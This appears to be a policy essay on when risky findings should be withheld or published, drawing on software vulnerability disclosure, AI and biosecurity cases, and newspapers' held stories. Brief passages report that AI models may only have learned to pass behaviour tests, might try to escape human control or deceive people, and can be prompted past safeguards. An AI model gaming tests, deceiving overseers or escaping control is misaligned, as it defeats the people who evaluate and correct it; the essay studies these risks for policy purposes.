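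Competence to judge these risks is also in doubt. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra concludes that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. Even well-informed judges can disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

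Defenders of withholding can reply that an imperfect judge is better than none, and the unilateralist's curse supports them. Bostrom and colleagues consider a deliberately arbitrary rule under which the tallest person who knows the secret decides for everyone. In the example of ten holders, this rule cuts the chance of a harmful release from 65% to 10%, even though the tallest person is no wiser than the other nine.

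A company that judges its own findings has its own reasons to want secrecy, so its mistakes will tend to favor withholding. Suppose a company makes 120 discoveries, of which 20 would be dangerous to publish and 100 would be useful. A neutral judge who is wrong 10% of the time publishes two of the dangerous ones and withholds ten of the useful ones. The company withholds all 20 dangerous ones, along with 60 useful ones that would embarrass it. This is still better than publishing everything if publishing a dangerous finding does more than three times as much harm as publishing a useful one does good. If it does more than 25 times as much harm, the company's decisions are better even than the neutral judge's, because the judge published two dangerous findings.

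The reply is therefore convincing for findings that could help someone cause a catastrophe, such as a method for making a more lethal virus, where even a biased judge of what to publish may be worth having. It is weak for ordinary incidents and misconduct, where publication seldom does that much harm and the company has the most to hide. A company allowed to withhold the most dangerous findings also has a reason to exaggerate the danger of embarrassing ones, so it shouldn't make the decision alone.

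Bostrom also identifies a risk that these calculations leave out. Norms of truthful reporting are valuable and fragile, and people who allow themselves convenient exceptions may erode them. Bostrom notes that this risk is itself an information hazard, and thinks it may be the strongest reason for allowing no exceptions.

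## The case for delay with a deadline and a limited audience

People who favour delay under fixed conditions agree that some findings are too dangerous to publish immediately. But they don't trust whoever holds a finding to decide when the danger has passed, so they would set the deadline when the delay begins, before the holder has a reason to extend it. Software security researchers have worked this way for years and kept records, which provide some evidence of how well it works.

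### From private report to publication

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw first reports it privately to the vendor or open-source project, with a technical description and often code that demonstrates the problem. Under Google Project Zero's rules (2019), the vendor has 90 days from the report to give users a fix. If it meets the deadline, Project Zero waits another 30 days while people install the fix, then publishes the details. Otherwise, Project Zero publishes at the deadline, even though users have no protection yet.

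The exceptions to the 90-day deadline are narrow. A vendor can have up to 14 extra days if it commits to releasing a fix in that time, which helps a company whose monthly update is due two days after the deadline. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets only seven days. If the vendor refuses to fix the flaw, Google's team publishes it and then treats it as an ordinary bug. By July 2025, Google had extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest delay, 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in processor design that many companies had to work around together.

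Project Zero also keeps the audience small. It normally refuses when organisations that rely on the faulty software ask to see a report early. When people shared reports more widely under embargo, the team saw more risk of leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent choices about whom to include. Tiered schemes for AI are likely to have the same problems, because they depend on lists of trusted recipients.

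But a small audience can leave out people who need to act. A chip maker may finish a fix months before the phone makers that use its chips add it to their products, a delay that Willis calls the "upstream patch gap". Project Zero began its trial of early public notices in 2025 mainly to alert those phone makers. Willis admitted that the notices would bring unwelcome attention to vendors whose software no other company builds on, but said that such vendors now received a minority of the team's reports.

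The trial was still running on 3 November 2026, when Google Project Zero listed 57 flaws from that year that vendors had dealt with. Only three had taken longer than 90 days, and the slowest took 101. Six more were past their deadline and still unfixed, five of them in Google's own Pixel phones and Android software. The team had reported the oldest on 17 March. The notices therefore let anyone see that Google was missing its own researchers' deadline.

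Outsiders can see how fast vendors write fixes, but the trial has mostly not shown how soon those fixes protect users. Willis hoped it would show how long after the first report a fix reaches someone's device, but for 46 of the 57 flaws, the date on which a user's device was first protected is "Unknown".

### Whether deadlines speed up repairs

For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors choose the publication date for security flaws. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of flaws within Project Zero's deadlines. One vendor responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

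These figures come from the team that runs the policy and have no comparison group, so vendors may have improved for other reasons over the same years. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors fix the flaws it reports before those reported by people who set no deadline. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from delaying other repairs, and it would shrink if everybody set deadlines.

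Better evidence comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010). It compared how quickly vendors released fixes before and after a flaw became public, using a public database and records from CERT/CC, an American body that coordinates the reporting of flaws. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet fixed a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix if the flaw was public.

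That large effect comes from publication itself. A deadline only threatens publication, and a vendor might respond less to a threat, or just as strongly if it believes the threat. A theoretical paper, *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, models the threat directly. A public body sets a protected period, during which the flaw stays secret, and the vendor decides when to release a fix. The vendor typically takes longer than is best for society, because users suffer much of the damage from an attack while the vendor pays for the repair. The public body therefore does better by shortening the period.

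The threat to publish at the deadline only works if the researcher sometimes carries it out by publishing unfixed flaws. Project Zero argues that this gives attackers very little, because it usually publishes one link in a chain of flaws, and an attacker skilled enough to supply the rest could probably have found another way in. This argument was more convincing when supplying the rest required scarce experts. Models such as Claude Mythos Preview can now do much of that work, so publishing an unfixed flaw is probably more dangerous than it was when Project Zero wrote its rules.

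### How often someone else finds the flaw

A long delay does little harm if nobody else is going to find the flaw. In 2017, two teams tried to measure how often flaws are rediscovered and got very different results.

In the RAND Corporation report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) from 2002 to 2016. Outsiders had found and disclosed under 1% of the flaws after 90 days and about 5.7% after a year. The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years, although a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half.

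Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined 2,679 records of mostly serious flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic. They found that two different parties had independently reported 12.7% of the flaws. The rate was 3.5% for OpenSSL, 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

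The two studies sampled different flaws. Those in the RAND collection belonged to skilled people who meant to keep using them and presumably preferred flaws that others would miss. Herr and colleagues counted flaws reported to vendors, often for a reward, in some of the world's most closely searched software. Many of the people who reported them used the same tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program junk data until it crashes. If Google's own fuzzer and an outsider both found a flaw, the study counted it as a rediscovery.

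Both studies probably miss the most worrying cases. As Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out, RAND measured how often flaws become public, but critics of secrecy mainly fear that a hostile intelligence agency will find the same flaw and keep quiet about it. Herr and colleagues' method similarly misses flaws found by criminals, who don't report them to vendors. Honest researchers also stop reporting a flaw once a fix is out, so some of the apparent rush of rediscoveries in the first month may only reflect when the reports stopped.

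Bug records can understate or overstate how often different people find the same flaw. In 2014 a Google researcher and a Finnish company found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other, after it had been in the code for years. OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. The first version of Herr and colleagues' study, however, counted some duplicates that Google's testing system had generated automatically. Correcting this and other problems lowered the rediscovery rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each.

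Herr and colleagues' figures are probably the better guide for a flaw that an AI model has found, because other people can run the same model, or a similar one, on the same code, much as bug hunters in 2017 ran the same fuzzers. The rate at which others find the same flaw may well be higher today than in either study.

### What a 90-day delay costs

A small model shows how the length of a delay trades off against the protection it buys. All of its numbers are illustrative.

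Suppose that other people rediscover a flaw at a constant rate λ, measured per month. The chance that at least one of them has found it after t months is

1 − e^(−λt)

where e is about 2.718. At a rate of 10% a month (λ = 0.1), a 90-day delay carries a chance of 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%, that someone else finds the flaw. The chance is just under 10% after one month, 45% after six months and 70% after a year.

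Suppose the vendor releases a fix on day 60, and half of the users who still lack it install it every 15 days. The researcher publishes on day 90, as Project Zero would, when 75% of users have the fix. By waiting, the researcher accepts a 26% risk that someone else finds the flaw in the meantime, but protects those users before every attacker can read about it.

We can compare this policy with others by counting the days on which an average user lacks the fix while some attacker knows about the flaw. To be pessimistic about delay, we assume that everyone who rediscovers the flaw is an attacker. We also assume that attackers can use a published flaw immediately.

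| Policy | Day the fix arrives | Days an average user is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once; the vendor works at its usual pace | 60 | 82 |
| Publish at once; the vendor works two and a half times as fast | 24 | 46 |
| Keep the flaw secret until day 90 | 60 | 14 |
| Keep the flaw secret until 30 days after a fix, with no deadline | 180 | 58 |

The speed in the second row comes from Arora and colleagues' estimate. Even at that speed, publishing at once does much worse than a 90-day delay. The two would be equal only if the chance of rediscovery within 90 days were about 87%.

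The comparison between the last two rows depends on the assumption that a vendor without a deadline takes 180 days. That is roughly how long Google's researchers remember vendors taking before they set deadlines. But if the vendor would have finished by day 60 anyway, the deadline makes no difference.

Deadlines might also need to shrink if AI speeds up rediscovery. In the model, tripling the rate of rediscovery would give a 30-day delay the same 26% risk that a 90-day delay has at the original rate. Anthropic's planned 30-day deadline for serious flaws would be about right for a change of that size, though nobody has measured how much the rate has risen. A shorter deadline also gives vendors less time, and if they can't write fixes any faster, more flaws will be published before they are fixed.

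### Flaws in models and in the tools that guard against them

Some AI findings are similar enough to software flaws for the same method to work. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a system for outsiders to report flaws in general-purpose AI models. Someone who found a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards, for example, would send the developer a standardised report. Developers would set up programmes to receive reports and give legal protection to people who test in good faith. A coordination centre would pass reports on to other developers, because a technique that works on one model often works on others.

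The developer can address a flaw of this kind by retraining the model or adding a filter, but the repair is less complete than a typical software patch. Blocking one form of words may leave many similar ones working, so a developer could meet its deadline for the reported flaw without making the model much safer.

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer is asking for something like a known toxin. *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) describes a Microsoft-led study that used openly available AI tools to redesign dangerous proteins so that they might still work but would look unfamiliar to this software, which missed many of them. Before publishing, the researchers worked with the software's makers on a patch, and the patched tools caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins that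 seemed most likely to remain harmful. Some of the study's data was still dangerous after the patch, so the researchers also had to decide what to do with it.

Since the remaining roughly 3% could still get through, the researchers did not publish everything. Anyone can read the paper and learn that the weakness existed and how well the patch works. IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, holds the sensitive data and code. It checks who is asking and why before it grants access, and sets stricter conditions for the more dangerous material. This lets other scientists with a good reason for access check the work. The arrangement relies on IBBIS to judge applicants well, and it may reject someone who had a good reason.

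### A capability with no patch

The Microsoft-led team could fix most of the problem because it lay in a handful of screening tools. A model that is generally good at designing proteins, or at breaking into networks, is a harder case. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* tries to adapt software disclosure to discoveries of such general capabilities. Dual-use here means the capability can help both attackers and defenders.

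The proposal divides the work among finders, a coordinator and defenders. Finders, who are mostly AI developers but could include independent researchers, send evidence of a capability to the coordinator, a US government office that Congress would set up. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the important ones to defenders, mainly working groups of government agencies, each with a lead agency responsible for acting. All this would happen before the public heard anything.

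Defenders could use the delay in several ways. Agencies could test how serious the capability is and strengthen whatever it threatens. AI companies could restrict their models, and companies that rent out computing power could tighten security and keep records of their users. In one of the proposal's two examples, a developer finds before release that its model is good at attacking computer systems, and the government and developers use that ability to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

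In the second, less encouraging example, people improve an open-source tool for biological design until it gives meaningful help in designing pathogens. Nobody can take the tool back from those who have already copied it, so the best governments can do is follow its progress and develop countermeasures, which could take years.

The proposal also acknowledges that no agency is clearly responsible for some newer dangers, such as models that act autonomously or deceive people. This is a serious problem for any deadline. Project Zero's deadline works because it puts pressure on a company that can fix the flaw and will be embarrassed if it doesn't. If no one is responsible for responding to a capability, a 90-day deadline puts pressure on no one, and the danger is just as great when the public learns of it 90 days later.

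A report of a software flaw describes one fault in one program, and a tester can confirm that a patch removes it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aerospace can usually specify and bound the ways a system might fail, but that nobody can yet do this for the most advanced AI systems. A developer may therefore have no test to prove that a dangerous capability is under control.

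The delay model supports a similar warning. Without a fix, the share of protected users stays at zero however long the secret lasts. Delay then postpones the harm, which has some value, but reduces it only if defenders use the time to protect users in some other way.

Coordinated disclosure still partly applies to capabilities, because defenders can often do something useful even when they can't remove the capability. A bank can't make a model worse at hacking, for example, but it can repair its own systems. However, coordinated disclosure assumes that a single event, the patch, will make publication safe, and that assumption doesn't hold for capabilities.

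### What could end the delay

Several other events could end the delay. One is evidence that the developer's safeguards work, such as a period in which independent testers try and fail to get past them. Another is that defenders have used their head start to finish a defined task, such as when the Project Glasswing partners repair the flaws that Mythos Preview found. Secrecy also loses most of its value when a rival announces or releases a model with the same ability. And if criminals start using the capability, potential victims need a warning within days, for the same reason that Project Zero cuts its deadline to seven days.

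A developer could name such events in advance, and outsiders could recognise most of them. But none is certain to happen, and the developer controls some of them. A company that would rather stay quiet could put off inviting the testers. So the delay also needs a final date.

The deadline should not force publication of everything. Announcing on a fixed day that a model has a dangerous capability, say 90 days after the developer confirms it, may encourage some imitators, but it lets everyone else prepare. It would be indefensible to publish a method for making a lethal virus on a fixed day if no countermeasure existed. Project Zero can publish unfixed flaws because the damage from any one of them is usually limited. When operational detail could help cause a catastrophe, the deadline should at most require a new decision about whether to publish it.

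Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, sets out a procedure for making such decisions. It covers safety research rather than incidents, though much of it would suit both. A researcher who wants to withhold something must bring the request to an infohazard committee, which includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert. The committee signs a form with five parts:

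- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible and how serious the harm is
- whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it
- how much the researchers will release, and to whom
- a date or condition for looking at the decision again

If any part is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. The burden of proof therefore falls on the person who wants secrecy, as advocates of prompt publication ask. The committee then records its decision in a public log, along with its members' names, the type of material withheld, the level of access and the review date. Anyone can challenge the restriction, or its continuation past the review date. A committee then reviews the decision again, with at least half its members having taken no part in the first review.

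One weakness is that the lead researcher helps to judge their own request. Another is that a company may replace the outside expert with its own safety team when the knowledge is proprietary, although it must still name an external reviewer for claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk. It might also be hard to find enough independent people. In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten papers on AI alignment, and none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. Ten papers assessed by one person are thin evidence, but they suggest that the field isn't used to outside scrutiny.

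A review date is also weaker than a deadline, because the committee can renew the restriction every time. Some material probably warrants repeated renewal. To guard against abuse, named people must sign the decision, and anyone can check the log for the next review date and complain if the review doesn't take place.

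## Held stories: protecting lives for hours or shielding a policy for years

A delay can have a fixed deadline without having a good reason. An official who asks an editor to hold a story may want to protect particular people until a danger has passed, such as soldiers on a mission that night, or may want to protect a policy from people who might object to it. Officials tend to say that lives are at risk in both cases, as they did when they asked the New York Times to delay its story on warrantless wiretapping.

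The length of a delay is an unreliable clue to its purpose. In 1945 Allied commanders held back the news of Germany's surrender for political reasons, but they wanted a delay of only 36 hours. The New York Times kept a kidnapping quiet for seven months to protect its reporter.

### A few hours for people in danger

On Sunday 21 October 1962, the New York Times was ready to report that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy telephoned James Reston, the paper's Washington bureau chief, told him about the plan to blockade the island, and asked him to hold the story until after a presidential address to the country. Kennedy said that if the Times revealed the plan, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev "could beat us to the draw", according to *Rewriting History*, Fay's undergraduate thesis on the press in the crisis. The paper's publisher, Orvil Dryfoos,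 agreed to wait, and Monday's edition only speculated about a crisis. The Washington Post's publisher also held back. Kennedy announced the blockade on Monday evening.

Kennedy had asked for 24 hours, and the editors could see for themselves when the reason for waiting ended. After Dryfoos died, Kennedy wrote to his widow that the decision "made far more effective our later actions". Clifton Daniel, then the managing editor, read the letter out in *Speech on Coverage of Bay of Pigs Buildup* (1966). Max Frankel, the reporter who had pieced the story together, at first argued that the paper had a right to print what it had found out for itself, though he changed his mind. John Oakes, who ran the editorial page, was therefore not quite right when he said in an interview held by Columbia University that he thought nobody inside or outside the newspaper had criticised Dryfoos for the decision.

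The delay also helped Kennedy politically. His advisers had believed Khrushchev would never take such a gamble. The Los Angeles Times' *Missile Crisis Launched a Terrible Fear* argues that an immediate story would have been about Kennedy's failure, whereas the front pages showed a president taking charge. Historians disagree about which motive mattered more. But asking for a day's delay would have been reasonable even if Kennedy had nothing to gain politically, since nuclear war was possible and he had a plan to carry out.

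The same excuse applies to less of what the administration did next. It kept reporters off the ships for the first days of the blockade, which led to loud protests, according to Time's *Quarantining the News*. It also hid its promise to remove American missiles from Turkey in exchange for the Soviet withdrawal. Fay defends the secrecy before Kennedy's speech but criticises what followed. The newspapers didn't know about the Turkish deal, however, so it wasn't a story they had held.

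A more recent case is harder to judge because people still disagree about what happened. American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a night raid on 3 January 2026. That evening, Semafor's *News organizations held off on reporting Venezuela raid* (2026) reported that the New York Times and the Washington Post had learned of the operation shortly before it began, but waited several hours to publish after the administration warned that a report could expose the troops. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the conversations. Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, said the next day that some outlets had received leaks and held them.

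Joe Kahn, the executive editor of the Times, denied it. He said his paper had no verified details of the operation and no story prepared, "nor did we withhold publication at the request of the Trump administration" (TheWrap's *NY Times Didn't Hold Maduro Capture Story at Trump Admin's Request*). Favakeh, a journalist writing for the media-watch group FAIR, objected that Semafor had never said the details were verified or the story written. That is true, but it doesn't answer Kahn's last point, which directly contradicts Semafor. The Post had not given its account when Favakeh wrote.

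If either paper did hold the story, it is unclear whether it should have. Many lawmakers objected that only Congress can declare war, and Columbia Journalism Review's *When to Publish News of War* (2026) asked whether the papers had enabled an illegal attack. It also acknowledged that the mission might already have been under way, in which case publishing could have led to far more bloodshed. Favakeh thinks exposing the plan could have saved the hundred or so people the air strikes killed.

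The timing makes this doubtful. Donald Trump approved the raid at 10:46 p.m. in Washington, and the attack began at around 2 a.m. in Venezuela, little more than two hours later. Congress could not have debated anything in that time. A report might have led Trump to call off the raid, or it might have gone ahead against defenders who were expecting it.

People needed weeks to debate whether an attack would be legal, but they didn't need to know when it would happen. On 27 December the Times had reported a possible plan for land operations by Delta Force, the army unit that later captured Maduro. Readers and members of Congress could have argued about that plan for a week without endangering anyone's life. Editors can often report a policy early while withholding the details of an operation.

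### Seven months for one reporter

In November 2008 kidnappers seized David Rohde, a New York Times reporter, outside Kabul, along with Tahir Ludin, a local journalist, and Asadullah Mangal, their driver. The Times asked other news organisations not to report the kidnapping, and at least 40 agreed. Wikipedia also kept the news out, with help from its founder, Jimmy Wales. The blackout continued even when a team that included Rohde won a Pulitzer Prize the following spring, according to the Canadian Journalism Foundation's *Kidnapped Times reporter escapes after seven months, news blackout lifted*. Rohde and Ludin escaped on 20 June 2009.

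Keller, the paper's executive editor, said that everyone with experience of kidnappings had told him publicity "raises his profile and his value to the kidnappers" (Strupp, in *In the Wake of Rohde Kidnapping, a Secret Controversy*). The silence protected specific people and would end when they were free, dead or already well known. No government had asked for it, and the public lost little it needed to judge a policy. This should be the easiest kind of long delay to defend.

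The complaint was mostly about fairness. Journalists report the kidnappings of aid workers, diplomats, tourists and soldiers, but apparently not of each other, according to *All the news that's fit to print?* (Griffin, 2009). Kathleen Carroll, the executive editor of the Associated Press (AP), replied that AP listened hard to any request to hold such a story, whoever made it. Another editor challenged the critics to find a request that the press had broadly ignored. But Kelly McBride, who teaches journalism ethics at the Poynter Institute, had complained that the outcome depended on "who is smart enough to ask". An aid worker's family may not know that it can ask, or how to reach foreign editors.

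In an open letter to Keller published by Poynter (2009), McBride pointed out that the driver was still a captive when the Times announced Rohde's escape. If publicity endangers hostages, she argued, the paper was endangering him. The kidnappers already knew that two of their prisoners had gone, so they learned little from the news, but worldwide coverage could still have led them to demand more for the driver. MPR News' *When should the media keep secrets?* (2009) noted that the Times had attached no editor's note to explain the difference in treatment.

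It is also unclear whether the silence helped. Nieman Lab's *Was the NYT wrong to conceal David Rohde's kidnapping?* (2009) found no evidence that it had saved Rohde's life, and some evidence that the kidnappers only wanted money. That motive doesn't refute Keller's argument, however, because publicity could have led the kidnappers to demand more.

Other kidnappings are also inconclusive. When kidnappers seized Jill Carroll of the Christian Science Monitor in Iraq in 2006, her paper broke the news after 48 hours, an international protest followed, and her captors released her after 82 days. The 2002 kidnapping of Daniel Pearl of the Wall Street Journal became world news, and his captors killed him. Bosnian Serb authorities had held Rohde himself prisoner in 1995, and public pressure helped free him within ten days. Several editors concluded that publicity helps when a government holds the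 captive and is dangerous when an irregular armed group does. That is plausible, but Carroll's release doesn't fit it well, and nobody can know how any of these cases would have ended with different coverage.

Clark Hoyt, the public editor of the Times, whose job was to assess the paper's conduct for its readers, said he would have made the same decision. He also reported that some readers and journalists thought it was hypocritical, according to the Canadian Journalism Foundation's *Reporting kidnapping*. Both views can be right, since the unfairness is a reason to offer other hostages the same silence but not much of a reason to have exposed Rohde.

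### Thirty-six hours for a ceremony

Edward Kennedy of the Associated Press was one of 17 reporters who watched Germany surrender at Reims, in France, at 2:41 a.m. on 7 May 1945. On the flight there, an American general had made them promise to report nothing until Allied headquarters allowed it, and officers told them this would take a few hours. After the ceremony the wait became 36 hours. Winston Churchill and Harry Truman had agreed to the delay so that Joseph Stalin could stage a second surrender in Berlin.

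Kennedy kept quiet at first. Then, at 2:03 that afternoon, German officials announced the surrender on the radio from Flensburg. The Allies already held the town, so Kennedy concluded that their censors must have approved the broadcast. He told the chief American censor that he could no longer hold the story. The censor waved him away, and Kennedy telephoned his report to London on a military line that the censors didn't monitor.

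The army briefly stopped the AP from sending any news from Europe and expelled Kennedy from France. More than 50 fellow correspondents signed a letter of protest after the army lifted its ban on the agency. The AP publicly rebuked Kennedy and then quietly dismissed him. In 2012 Tom Curley, the AP's chief executive, apologised and said Kennedy "did everything just right", according to the Daily Herald's *AP apologizes for firing reporter over WWII scoop*.

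The AP judged different things in 1945 and 2012. Kent Cooper, its general manager in 1945, held that a reporter can't decide alone that a promise has lapsed while the people who imposed it still think it is in force. Curley considered the embargo's purpose and thought the agency had no duty to obey it once it was plainly political and protected no troops. *The Fight of His Life*, in Nieman Reports, recounts that the military accused Kennedy of causing a security risk, but he saw no military secret in news that the Germans had already broadcast.

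Curley is more persuasive about the embargo than about Kennedy's conduct. Kennedy hadn't told his own editors about the embargo, so they published the story without knowing they were breaking it. Wes Gallagher, who replaced him in Paris, told General Eisenhower that he would have done the same, "except that I'd have telephoned you first". Curley wasn't entirely detached, since he had co-written the introduction to Kennedy's memoir. The AP was also still holding stories when he apologized. On the Media pointed out that his apology came in the same week as news that the agency had delayed a report on a bomb plot in Yemen.

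The embargo failed partly because those who imposed it changed its terms after the reporters had agreed, then let somebody else announce the news. Even after that, the censors kept blocking the other 16 reporters, so the AP had an exclusive for a day and the reporters who had kept their promise lost the story. AI companies that ask outside evaluators or reporters to wait could easily make the same mistakes. If a company moves the date for its own convenience, people who agreed to a short delay have little reason to accept another.

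### Places the papers wouldn't name

Priest (2005) reported in the Washington Post that the CIA was holding some of its most important al-Qaeda captives in a secret prison at a Soviet-era compound in Eastern Europe. Senior officials had spent about two weeks persuading the paper not to name the Eastern European countries involved, arguing that terrorists might retaliate against those countries and that naming them could disrupt counterterrorism work. Len Downie, the paper's executive editor, mentioned both dangers on CNN but gave more weight to the disruption of intelligence work, which he introduced with the words "or more importantly" (Democracy Now!'s *Covering Up Torture at Pentagon's Request* (2005)).

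The Post's article said that exposure could bring political condemnation and legal challenges, particularly in foreign courts. FAIR's *The Consequences of Covering Up* argued that these were the disruption officials feared. Courts are supposed to disrupt a programme that is illegal where it operates. FAIR accepted that retaliation was possible, but thought it much more predictable that prisoners would be abused if the prisons stayed open and secret.

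The omission shows a limit to the advice to publish the fact and hold back the detail. A country's name was a detail that a terrorist might have used, but it was also the fact that a prosecutor or member of parliament there needed before asking any questions. Anonymous reports of AI incidents can have the same problem. Engineers elsewhere may learn from an incident at an unnamed company, but the company's customers won't know to ask it what happened.

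The secret lasted about a day. On 3 November the Financial Times reported that Human Rights Watch had used flight records to identify the likely hosts. Columbia Journalism Review, which had thought the Post's reason sound, remarked on how quickly this had happened. Human Rights Watch had correctly identified Poland and Romania, but it might have been wrong. In that case, FAIR noted, countries with no part in the programme would have faced the danger of retaliation. The Post could have corrected such a mistake only by revealing what it had promised to withhold.

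Peter Kornbluh of the National Security Archive, a group that collects declassified documents, said the Post was "loosely enabling" secret detention and abuse (On the Media's *Prison Break*). Priest won a Pulitzer Prize for the reports in 2006. The prize honoured what she revealed, so it is poor evidence that the omission was right.

The other secret place was a base in Saudi Arabia from which the CIA flew armed drones over Yemen. The Post, the New York Times and the AP all knew about the flights from 2011, but didn't name the country at the government's request. They later gave different reasons. The AP said officials had warned that extremists would attack the base, "endangering people directly" (MPR News' *You can't spell 'secret' without 'A' 'P'* (2013)). The Post cited operations against an al-Qaeda affiliate and cooperation with Saudi Arabia. Dean Baquet, by then managing editor of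 the Times, said "The Saudis might shut it down because the citizenry would be very upset" (The New York Times' *The Times Was Right to Report at Last* (2013)).

By Baquet's account, the policy needed protection from public opinion. Fox News and the Times of London had already reported the location in 2011, as Dawn noted. Baquet told HuffPost that officials still wanted it withheld because the story would get more attention and credence in his paper or the Post. Bostrom called this kind of risk an attention hazard, and the concern may have some merit. But almost any government could use the same argument to keep an embarrassing fact out of the newspapers that people believe.

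The arrangement ended in February 2013, when the Times decided to name the country. John Brennan, who had built the drone programme, was about to face the Senate as the nominee for CIA director. The Post heard of the Times's plan and published too, and the AP followed.

Stephen Ward, a journalism ethicist, objected that if naming the base had been dangerous, Brennan's nomination didn't make it safe. The Times could answer that it was weighing the danger against the value of the news, which the nomination had increased. Its Washington bureau chief said that after months of monitoring the matter, the paper knew of no specific threats. But the public had good reason to care earlier, since the CIA, according to American officials, had first used the base in September 2011 to kill Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen.

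Margaret Sullivan, then the public editor of The New York Times, proposed in the paper's *Keeping Secrets* (2013) that editors should keep a government's secret only for a "clear, direct and life-threatening reason", such as troop movements in wartime. She concluded that the drone base "didn't clear that bar". Her test would allow the 1962 delay, and probably one for soldiers about to land in Venezuela. But it is less decisive than it looks, because the AP's account of the drone base describes a direct threat to life and Baquet's doesn't. An editor applying the test has to ask for evidence of the threat and check later whether it still exists.

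### The Bay of Pigs, as printed and as remembered

The best-known example of a held story, the New York Times's coverage of the Bay of Pigs invasion, was barely held back. In April 1961, Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed there to overthrow Fidel Castro, and his forces defeated them within three days. According to legend, the Times knew of the plan beforehand and suppressed the story at President Kennedy's request, when publishing it might have stopped the disaster.

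In fact the Times ran the story on its front page on 7 April, ten days before the landing, under the headline "Anti-Castro Units Trained To Fight At Florida Bases". Two days later it reported that exile leaders were "preparing a thrust" against Castro and described their aims.

Editors did change Tad Szulc's article of 7 April, which originally said that the invasion was imminent and that the CIA was behind it. The managing editor, Turner Catledge, cut the first claim because it was a prediction. He replaced references to the CIA with vaguer ones to American involvement because the paper might not be able to document the agency's role. He also shrank the headline from four columns to one, which infuriated some of his staff.

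In The Conversation's *60 years after Bay of Pigs, New York Times role and myth*, the historian W. Joseph Campbell calls these edits "modest and judicious". He found no evidence that Kennedy knew of the article in advance. White House logs show no calls to senior Times executives on 6 April, the day the editors worked on it, and Kennedy spent the late afternoon on the presidential yacht with the British prime minister. GBH's *The New York Times and the Bay of Pigs* (2016), whose author had researched the episode separately in the 1980s, agrees that Catledge acted for journalistic reasons. It adds that Dryfoos and Reston were wary of interfering in national security, so fact-checking wasn't the only concern at the paper.

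Much of the legend comes from Kennedy himself. Soon after the invasion he met a group of editors at the White House and read them a list of disclosures he considered premature, mostly from the Times. In an aside at that meeting, he told Catledge that if the paper had printed more, it would have "saved us from a colossal mistake". He told Dryfoos much the same in September 1962. But he had first reacted to the coverage with fury, complaining to his press secretary that Castro didn't need agents in America because "All he has to do is read our papers".

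Kennedy's later remark is weak evidence that fuller reporting would have stopped the invasion, because making it let him share the blame and flatter two men who were useful to him. Reston thought the invasion would have gone ahead anyway, but he had preferred not to publish the story at all, which gave him his own reason to think fuller reporting would have made no difference.

The legend still affects how people judge other cases. Kornbluh called the Post's silence about the prisons the most important newspaper capitulation since the Bay of Pigs. The Times repeated the story of a White House request in its 2016 obituary of Castro, though Campbell calls that story "utter fancy". Favakeh used the legend in 2026 to criticise the papers over Venezuela. People who favour prompt publication should probably stop using the example, since it mostly shows editors cutting two claims they couldn't vouch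 for.

### The cases together

| Case | What editors left out or held | Who asked | How long | Reason given | Later judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German surrender, 1945 | The news that Germany had surrendered | Allied commanders | 36 hours planned; the AP published on the first day | Stalin wanted a second ceremony | The AP dismissed its reporter, then apologised in 2012 |
| Bay of Pigs, 1961 | The CIA's role and the claim that an invasion was imminent | Nobody outside the paper, on the evidence | The story itself ran on time | Editors could not confirm either point | Kennedy wished for more; Campbell rejects the tale of suppression |
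| Missiles in Cuba, 1962 | The missiles and the planned blockade | President Kennedy | About a day | Khrushchev might act first | Oakes approved; historians dispute Kennedy's motives |
| CIA prisons, 2005 | The names of host countries in Eastern Europe | Senior American officials | No end date; others named them within about a day | Retaliation and harm to intelligence work | Kornbluh and FAIR condemned it |
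| David Rohde, 2008–2009 | His kidnapping | The New York Times | Seven months | Publicity would raise his value to the kidnappers | Hoyt approved; McBride objected |
| Drone base, 2011–2013 | Its location in Saudi Arabia | The CIA and the administration | More than a year | Attack on the base, or its closure by the Saudis | Sullivan and Ward criticised it |
| Venezuela raid, 2026 | What reporters had heard about the raid | The administration, according to Semafor; the Times denies it | Several hours | The safety of American troops | Favakeh condemned it; Columbia Journalism Review wanted more facts |

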